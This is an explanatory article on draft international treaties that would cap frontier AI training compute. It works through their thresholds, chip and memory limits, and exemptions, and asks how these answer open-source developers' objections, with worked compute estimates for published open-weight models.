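# How draft treaties on frontier AI answer open-source objections: exemptions, licences, supervised access and shared computing

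## What the draft treaties limit and what open-source developers object to

Draft treaties on frontier AI are proposed international agreements that would ban training the most powerful AI models or allow it only under licence. Researchers and campaigners have written several since 2023. Most aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at every kind of thinking, until someone has shown how to keep it under control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary risk management supports this aim, because many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10% and no other field of public safety would accept those odds.

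Draft treaties that limit which AI models developers may train would also limit which models people can download, mostly as a side effect, because developers can't publish models they aren't allowed to train. Companies, universities and volunteer groups now publish many capable models for anyone to use and alter. Open-source developers object to the limits on several grounds, and drafters have written exemptions, graded licences and sharing schemes that meet some of those objections.

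### Weights and what publishing them allows

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. An automated training process adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. The finished file holds what the model has learned, and anyone who has it can run the model and change it.

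Most leading companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A model is "open source" in the strict sense only if the developer also publishes the code and information about the training data, so that others could build something similar. Few well-known models meet that standard, though people in the field often call open-weight models "open source" too.

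Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own machines, without an account or a company logging their queries. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples so that it handles, say, Welsh or radiology reports. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, often cheaply. Publishing the weights gives everyone what auditors call white-box access. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes this as access that can extend to the weights, the model's internal signals while it works, and the ability to fine-tune it. With black-box access, auditors can only type questions and read answers, as any customer can.

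Developers cannot recall model weights once others have downloaded them. Deleting the original file or changing the licence leaves the copies in place. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, and takedown requests did not reverse the leak. The treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) requires states to rehearse stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for example by withdrawing API access. A developer can do this with a hosted model, but not with one already on thousands of private hard drives. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using weights already released, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

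### Counting the computation in a training run

If release is irreversible, the last safe moment to intervene is before training finishes, so a regulator needs to tell in advance which models will be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training it. Like most drafters, they instead use training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. Developers can estimate it beforehand, and it depends on expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies make.

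The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models a rule of thumb, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised in a 2020 paper on scaling laws, gives the total:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split the training text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to process a token, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3 activates about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>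 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> that Scher and colleagues give.

FLOP, a quantity of computation, is easily confused with FLOP/s, a speed. Drafts that regulate hardware use the speed, and some express it in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI. Two thousand H100s running at half that speed would complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in a little under six weeks, while a single one would need more than two centuries.

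The formula covers a single pass of ordinary training, and the drafts differ on what else to count. Miotti counts 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher, and their definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and large searches for good settings. The broadest definition is in *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre also counts the computation used to produce the training data. If another AI wrote part of the training text, the computation used for that AI is included, and so on back until a human has changed the material significantly. Developers of small open models often train on text from larger ones, so under Aguirre's definition a small model could have a very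 large compute total.

### The drafts and their status

Miotti's treaty is among the earliest of these texts. It is a complete treaty, with a preamble, numbered articles and rules for ratification, and it borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti now runs ControlAI, a campaign group, and in 2024 he wrote *A Narrow Path* with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, a plan to hold off superintelligence for twenty years, first through national rules and then through a treaty. ControlAI's shorter, undated brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* outlines a national licensing authority but no treaty. In another brief, *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres because it would miss the real danger, and call for a prohibition on superintelligence itself.

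Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and suggested a more permissive one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which bans nothing outright. Government AI safety institutes would audit each model above a compute threshold during development, and states would have to pause any whose risk the institutes found unacceptable.

Two of the drafts share much of their wording. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its writers state that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a reworked version, the agreement by Scher and colleagues (the "MIRI draft"). The two differ most in who makes decisions.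 The book's treaty has a council of fifteen states, ten of them elected, which decides most matters by majority vote. The MIRI draft's council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto.

| Draft | Date | Legal form | Main prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | Full treaty text | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI above a compute cap |
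| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Policy plan leading to a treaty | Building superintelligence, for twenty years |
| ControlAI | Undated | Outline of a national regulator | Superintelligence and certain dangerous capabilities; large training runs need a licence |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | Essay with policy proposals | Training or running AI above global compute limits |
| Scholefield and colleagues | 2025 | List of treaty provisions | Continuing to develop a model that auditors find unacceptably risky |
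| If Anyone Builds It | 2025 | Annotated treaty text | Building superintelligence; training above a compute cap; certain research |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | November 2025 | Annotated agreement between the US and China, open to others | Building superintelligence; training above a compute cap; certain research |

All of these proposals come from researchers or campaigners, and no government has adopted any of them. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, and treat their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, restates the fifteen articles and sketches a path to adoption that begins with a joint US-Chinese promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in conference proceedings in July,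 still built around a coalition led by the two countries. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* is a draft for states too weak to compete in the race, which would instead form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

Politicians have proposed bans on superintelligence during 2026 but have not taken up any of the draft treaties. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British lawmakers from both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes a national ban, a pause on advanced development until a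 new regulator is running, and a requirement that the government seek international agreements.

All 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a second session is due in New York in May 2027 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). When world leaders at the UN called in September for restraint in the superintelligence race, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls and said the situation needed practical solutions. On the largest obstacle, Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, concedes that Washington has minimal appetite for international cooperation, but argues that people once said the same of nuclear non-proliferation.

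### Training, release and research

A treaty can restrict training a model, publishing its weights, or publishing research on how to train models. Each restriction affects different people, though critics and supporters often treat all three as "banning open source".

Nearly every draft mainly limits training. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires inspection of runs in a band below that ceiling. By the drafters' own figures, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used roughly four and five times the permitted compute, so training them would have been illegal whether or not their makers released the weights. In that respect the drafts treat open and closed developers alike, and their writers need not take a position on whether openness is itself dangerous. Open models would still reach the ceiling soon after closed ones, because they trail by only a few months,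 according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*.

Publication of weights gets much less attention. Article IV of the MIRI draft, which governs training, has no rule against posting a model online once inspectors have approved the training run and it has finished. The draft restricts open release indirectly, by limiting the size of model that anyone may lawfully make. Miotti's treaty is the clearest exception. It prohibits developing, transferring, possessing or using systems above the cap, so uploading the weights of such a system would count as transfer, and keeping a downloaded copy, even an old file on a student's laptop, would on a literal reading count as possession.

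The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also limits research, because a cap on compute alone would prevent less and less as algorithms improve. On the estimate they use, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so after three years a developer could match a given model with about a twenty-seventh of the original compute. Article VIII restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities or cut the resources needed for superintelligence. An international body would sort this research into a controlled class, which it would monitor, and a banned class, which states must not allow anyone to fund, teach, host or publish.

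This article may matter more than the compute ceiling to open-source developers in the strict sense, because publishing training code means publishing training methods. Article VIII has no minimum size, so a group could train a tiny model, far below any compute threshold, and still break the agreement by describing a much more efficient way to train it. Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and restricts all distributed or decentralised training methods, along with methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Volunteer projects without a data centre work on exactly these methods. The MIRI draft narrows the restriction to methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the compute limits. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but defend theirs as necessary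 because capabilities would otherwise keep rising by whatever means the treaty left open.

### The six objections

Most open-source advocates developed their arguments in response to legislation, chiefly the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. These arguments also apply to the draft treaties, which rely on the same tools of compute thresholds, licences and audits.

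Open-source developers object most often to the burden on small developers. A large company can pay lawyers and auditors and wait months for approval, but a university group or a handful of volunteers cannot, so identical rules would drive out small developers first. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing open models, made this case in a 2023 paper with GitHub, EleutherAI and others, and asked the EU to make obligations proportional to a developer's means.

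Researchers fear losing access to the models they study. Much work on how models function, including work on making them safe, requires the weights. An outsider with only an API must trust the company's account of the model and can lose access suddenly. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, led Pythia, which released 16 models with 154 snapshots of each taken during training, so that anyone could trace how abilities form. No company offers such snapshots through an API.

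Open-source developers also object that restrictions concentrate power. If only licensed firms and governments may hold the strongest models, the technology that most needs outside scrutiny is held by those best placed to abuse it, and the public has no comparable models to check them with. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that licensing and surveillance of models could create this imbalance in the name of preventing harm.

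Open-source developers also object that a ban would be futile. Capable weights are already public, the cost of matching them falls every year, and criminals and hostile states would keep using the models after law-abiding users had given them up. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have repeatedly defended open models, argued similarly in 2023 that licensing could not keep AI out of the wrong hands and that the effort should go into defences against misuse instead.

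Dependence on providers is a commercial worry and, for many countries, a political one. Anyone who rents a model can lose it if the owner raises the price, changes the model or obeys an order from its government. Mark Zuckerberg made the commercial argument in a 2024 letter defending Meta's open releases, citing years of building products under Apple's rules. Miotti recounts that in 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to disable them. Such an order could not have disabled weights already on a user's own machine.

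The last objection is that the limits will tighten later. An exemption that is generous at signing is worth little if officials can lower the threshold afterwards, and they will always have a reason to, because better algorithms make small models more capable. The technical premise comes from Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab when it released open-weight multilingual models. She argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, which leaves no natural level at which to fix a threshold. She concluded that thresholds would fail to reduce risk, which is different from predicting that they will be lowered. The drafts give that fear some support, since the opening summary of Miotti's treaty states that its thresholds "will need to be lowered over time".

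## Exemptions for training below a compute threshold

The burden on small developers is the easiest of the open-source objections to address in a legal text, because drafters can exempt small training runs. Article IV, paragraph 3 of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues lets states, and everyone within their borders, carry out training runs of less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP "without oversight or approval" from the coalition's technical body, the agency that would run the agreement from day to day.

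### Three bands of training

Under the MIRI draft, a developer first estimates how much compute a training run will use. If the estimate is below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which the draft calls the Monitored Threshold, the developer can start at once without telling anyone. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer's government must report the run beforehand and inspectors must approve it. Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the Strict Threshold, the draft prohibits the run unless the technical body has granted a special exemption. Article IV of the book's treaty sets the same two thresholds and also lets developers train freely below the lower one. Both texts separately cap further training of existing models at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

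Much current research would fit inside the exemption. *Search From the Start* (2026), a November paper on building search into the first stage of training, reports runs of up to 2.35 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than a quarter of the limit. *LinMix* (2026) describes a method for choosing how much training text to take from each kind of source. Its largest models have 4 billion parameters, and each used 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train on 80 billion tokens.

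The MIRI draft counts a large search for good settings as a training run, but it has no rule for deciding when many small runs make one search. To find good mixtures, LinMix trained more than 7,000 very small models and 44 larger ones, which together took about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens formula. A strict inspector could treat the project as a single run at about three times the threshold.

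The exemption also covers only the computation. Developers below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use any technique, while those above it must keep to an official whitelist, but the research restrictions in Article VIII apply to everyone. *If Anyone Builds It* restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, and Article II of that treaty lists data curation among those methods. Under that text, the LinMix researchers could have trained their models freely, but their research would still have been restricted. The MIRI draft is worded more narrowly and probably would not restrict their work.

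### The sixteen-chip rule

A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce on unmonitored machines, so the draft treaty adds a second exemption, for hardware. States must bring every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities, but owners may keep smaller clusters where they like. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that individuals rarely own that many. Two standard eight-chip servers reach the limit, so a third in the same building would exceed it. In computing speed, the limit is equivalent to nearly fifty RTX 4090 gaming cards.

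The drafters chose the number so that it would work together with the training limits. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit format that some developers now use for training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half that speed on average, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second

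10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

Both times double in 16-bit arithmetic. Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the Monitored Threshold in a week or two without any inspector noticing, although doing so without approval would be illegal. The drafters accept this because they care more about the prohibited band, which would take two years of continuous running to reach and so is impractical to reach in secret. A lower chip limit would close more of the gap, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find already. They say the limit may still have to fall to eight chips. According to a note in the book's treaty, the book itself describes that limit as clearly safe.

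The MIRI draft also has a memory limit, which the book's treaty lacks. An unmonitored cluster may hold at most 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because the drafters want to prevent illicit training spread over many small clusters. Newer chips carry more memory, so this limit often applies first. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so ten of them exceed it. Search From the Start used 16 H200s for some runs and 16 of the faster B200s for others, and LinMix used 16 or 32 GH200s with 96 gigabytes each, all of which are over the limit.

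Both groups could still work in a declared facility without permission for the training run, but the machine would be under continuous verification, which under Article VII can include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and declarations of what the chips are doing. Every supercomputer and most university clusters would fall in this class. A laboratory with three servers in a basement might have to move them into a larger data centre and log in remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, since customers of cloud companies already work that way. It probably isn't onerous for an academic, but it removes much of the benefit for someone who wants an open model precisely so that no outsider can watch or interrupt its use.

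The memory limit also affects people who only want to run models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even when compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, too much to fit in the accelerator memory of an unmonitored cluster. DeepSeek-V4, at a little over half the size, would fit. Some hobbyists run large models on Apple desktop computers, whose processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. Three of these machines with 512 gigabytes each would exceed the limit if shared memory counts, but the draft does not specify whether it does or exactly what qualifies as an AI chip.

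### Why the ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty sets the same ceiling, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but has a much smaller exemption, with regulation starting at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Above that threshold, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow appropriate safeguards. The text suggests risk assessments, security requirements and outside audits. The 760-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 had already exceeded that threshold in 2020, with 1.37 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP of training compute, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). A model that size runs on an ordinary laptop, and the treaty, read literally, would require its user to demonstrate compliance.

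Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times higher. The sixteen-chip cluster would need two thousand years to reach it. The ceilings differ mainly because they have different purposes. Miotti and the MIRI drafters want to stop general AI from becoming more capable, so they set the ceiling below the compute used by existing models such as Google's PaLM, a 2022 model that took 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Aguirre wants to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and picked a figure above the compute used for any system trained by March 2025. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For that he relies on licences and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Models at least ten times below the ceiling could be exempt from strict liability,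 but open-weight models get no exemption from the safety criteria.

Aguirre's margin is shrinking. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, the first notable model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 if the trend holds.

The two figures are also closer than they look because the proposals count computation differently. Under the MIRI draft, a person who fine-tunes an existing model counts only their own computation, while Aguirre adds the computation that went into the original model. Reporting in Aguirre's scheme starts at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone who fine-tuned that model for an afternoon would therefore have to file a report under Aguirre's scheme but would be exempt under the MIRI draft.

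### Where existing open models fall

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper behind the Chinchilla model, estimates the mix of model size and training text that yields the best model for a fixed amount of compute. By one of its methods, the best model under a limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would have about 9 billion parameters and be trained on about 190 billion tokens. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it would have about 80 billion parameters and be trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

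Developers now train small models for much longer than that recipe recommends, because small models are cheap to run. The longer training uses correspondingly more compute. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that Qwen3-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, more than the largest GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters.

The table applies the MIRI limits to models whose developers published weights. The Pythia token count, 300 billion, comes from *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024). The figures for OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 32B come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The figure for Apertus comes from *Apertus* (2025), which counts the operations layer by layer instead of using the short formula.

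| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 5.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6 × 2.8 billion × 300 billion | Exempt |
| Pythia-12B | 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion | Needs approval |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 6 × 1 billion × 9 trillion | Needs approval |
| OLMo 7B | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Developer's estimate | Needs approval |
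| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | Needs approval |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 32 billion × 6.1 trillion | Prohibited |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Developer's estimate | Prohibited |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion | Prohibited |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | Prohibited |
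| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Estimate cited by Scher and colleagues | Prohibited |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Developer's estimate | Prohibited |

Hardly any general-purpose model that people now download would have been exempt. Google's Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest, was trained with 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and comes close to qualifying.

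The figure for gpt-oss-120b is the least certain. The model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained on. To reach 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the formula, it would have needed more than 160 trillion tokens, over four times as many as Qwen3, so the true total may well be lower. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives the training time as 2.1 million H100-hours. A run of that length would exceed the ceiling if the chips averaged 13% of their 16-bit peak speed. The model probably belongs in the prohibited band, but exceeds the ceiling by less than the drafters' figure suggests.

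The formula gives a rough answer for Kimi K3 even without a published compute figure. If Moonshot used only as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3, the model could use no more than about 11 billion parameters per token, or 0.4% of its total, and stay under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5%, so Kimi K3 is almost certainly far above the ceiling. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the model third in July, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Any other open model that competes with the leading closed ones is very likely far above the ceiling too.

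### Research models that nobody could train again

Three of the prohibited models in the table are open source in the strict sense. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, made OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 32B. Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing centre made Apertus. Because the training data for these models is public, outsiders can trace a behaviour back to the text that caused it, which they can't do with a model like Llama, whose training data is secret.

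Ai2 would lose fairly little in scale. At 32 billion parameters, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough to train on 5.2 trillion tokens, compared with the 6.1 trillion used for Olmo 3, so a slightly shorter run would be lawful with approval. The Swiss team would have to cut its training text from about 15 trillion tokens to 2.4 trillion, or build a much smaller model. Nobody could legally repeat either original run from its published recipe to check a result, unless the technical body made an exception.

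None of these groups is a giant company. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million for about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, excluding some preparation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Ai2's later accounting, adds about 4.9 million processor-hours on a US government supercomputer, which the team used to write synthetic training text. The MIRI draft wouldn't count those hours, because that work didn't adjust any of the model's weights, but Aguirre would.

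### Who is spared the burden

Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that hobbyists wouldn't cross by accident, and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is high enough for hobbyists and most people who adapt existing models. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books, takes about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, one two-thousandth of the limit. The owner of a gaming computer could do this every week for decades before the total reached 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

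Larger adaptation projects do exceed the limit. AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds models for Southeast Asian languages by giving existing models long additional training. According to Buy versus Build an LLM, it trained its 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on about 200 billion additional tokens. The formula puts that at 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, just over the limit. For its 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the same number of tokens comes to 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. These projects, which exist because commercial providers serve the languages poorly, would need international approval.

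The exemption covers only small training budgets. At $2 per H100-hour, the rate the Olmo 3 team uses, the drafters' figure of a week on 16 chips comes to about $5,600. Real training is less efficient. Ai2 needed about 1.05 million GPU-hours to pretrain its 32-billion-parameter model, which implies about $18,000 per 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Projects would therefore need approval once their training budget reached somewhere between $6,000 and $18,000. At that scale, the staff time needed to apply and to prepare all the code and data for inspection could easily cost more than the training.

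EleutherAI's Pythia models show how this would affect a volunteer group. Four of the sixteen, two with 6.9 billion parameters and two with 12 billion, would have needed approval. Repeating one of the 12-billion-parameter runs would cost roughly $12,000 to $40,000 at the same rates. EleutherAI trained its early models largely on donated computing time and had few paid staff. The burden objection is about how many people are available to deal with regulators, but a compute threshold measures the size of the run, so it treats such a group as a sizeable developer. The exemption comes close to the proportionate rules that Hugging Face asked for in the case of individuals, but not in the case of collaborations like EleutherAI.

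The exemption offers even less to groups that want to train open models people would choose over commercial ones. They can't train such models below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and after a few more years of progress at the leading companies, they probably couldn't have done so below 10<sup>24</sup> either. The draft would hold those companies to the same ceiling for new models, which reduces the competitive harm. But closed models trained before the agreement would stay in use, and a new open project couldn't lawfully match their scale.

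### Does the buffer argument hold?

Scher and colleagues put the ceiling slightly below the leading models of 2025. They expect models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP not to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they want a buffer because better algorithms will make the same amount of compute produce more capable models. They justify the lower line by noting that models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP have so far seemed harmless. This is hard to dispute, since Gemma 3 1B, just above that line, answered only 35% of the questions correctly on a test of primary-school arithmetic in Ai2's comparison.

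Ai2's figures also support the premise that the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. OLMo 7B, a revised version of it, and DCLM 7B, a model from an academic collaboration, all used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and were released within a few months of each other in 2024. Their average scores on ten tests were 38, 51 and 57. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25%, OLMo 7B scored 28% and DCLM 7B scored 64%. Much of the gain came from better selection of training text. In November 2024, Ai2's OLMo 2 7B scored slightly higher on average than Llama 3.1 8B with a quarter of the compute.

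Such comparisons make the newer model look somewhat better than it is. Ai2 set aside four of the ten tests while developing OLMo 2, and Llama still scored higher on three of them. The fourth was the arithmetic test, part of which the team had used during development. Progress is clear enough, but its measured speed depends a good deal on the test.

Chinese and open-model companies provide evidence at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. The companies with less money evidently get a lot out of their chips. But they have also been building bigger models,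 as Kimi K3 shows, so not all of their progress would be possible under a fixed compute limit.

How long the buffer lasts is a matter of arithmetic. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, and dangerous abilities first appear at a scale of S FLOP with 2025 methods, a run at the ceiling C will reach them after

years = log(S ÷ C) ÷ log 3

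With C at 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would match DeepSeek-V3 after about one year. If the danger starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly the scale of Grok-3, the buffer is a little over four years, and at 10<sup>27</sup> it is just over six. Raising the ceiling to 10<sup>25</sup> would shorten each period by 2.1 years, but it would also make every model in the table lawful to train, including Apertus and both of Ai2's. The groups behind those models therefore bear much of the burden of the lower ceiling.

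The drafters reasonably reply that nobody knows S and that an overshoot might be irreversible. They add that progress comes in jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of seven on its own, equal to about two years' progress. A similar discovery could use up the difference between the two ceilings as soon as someone published it.

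But the halt is also meant to last for decades if necessary, and if progress continued at a factor of three a year, neither ceiling would hold for even a decade. The halt would therefore depend mostly on the research restrictions. If those slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling would keep models short of Grok-3's scale for about eleven years and the 10<sup>25</sup> ceiling for just under six. Progress might also slow because small models now learn partly from text written by larger ones. A treaty that stopped new large models would stop the supply of better models to learn from, though the existing ones would remain.

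## Models already released and later changes to them

Under the MIRI draft, anyone who holds the weights of DeepSeek-V3 or Apertus 70B when the agreement takes effect could keep running them, but nobody could lawfully train the same models again. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above their ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in mid-2025. Many of those models' weights were already public, so they concluded that it was "not feasible to prevent people from using them". The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made a similar promise about existing models in its licensing proposal.

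This exemption is the drafters' main answer to the objection that a ban would be futile. They agree that no treaty can recall a published file, and instead try to control what people turn it into. The exemption also helps researchers who need weights to study and companies that don't want to depend on a provider, since both can keep the models they have, although they would get nothing much better. This answer works only if the released models are safe enough to leave in circulation for decades and hard to turn into something much more dangerous.

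### Why any training of an old model counts as post-training

Article II of the MIRI draft distinguishes pre-training from post-training. Pre-training is the first long run, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, and post-training is any later run. All training of a model created before the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the technique. *If Anyone Builds It* has the same sentence.

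That sentence limits a developer who continues pre-training DeepSeek-V3 to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the allowance for a model trained from scratch. Without it, the developer could train the model for almost another 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and present the result as a new model within the ceiling. California's SB 1047 drew a comparable line between a model and its derivatives.

The lower threshold also applies to models already released, so fine-tuning one with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that approved runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, but inspectors would treat any newer algorithm as evidence of illegal research.

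### How many tokens the limit allows

Rearranging the usual formula gives the amount of text a fine-tuner can use:

tokens = FLOP ÷ (6 × parameters used per token)

A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. One with 70 billion parameters needs 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, so 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough for about 24 billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so the same budget covers 45 billion tokens, almost twice as many as for the smaller dense model. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

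| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens without approval (10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) | Tokens at the legal maximum (10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion | 8 billion | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| Dense, 70 billion | 70 billion | 24 billion | 238 billion |
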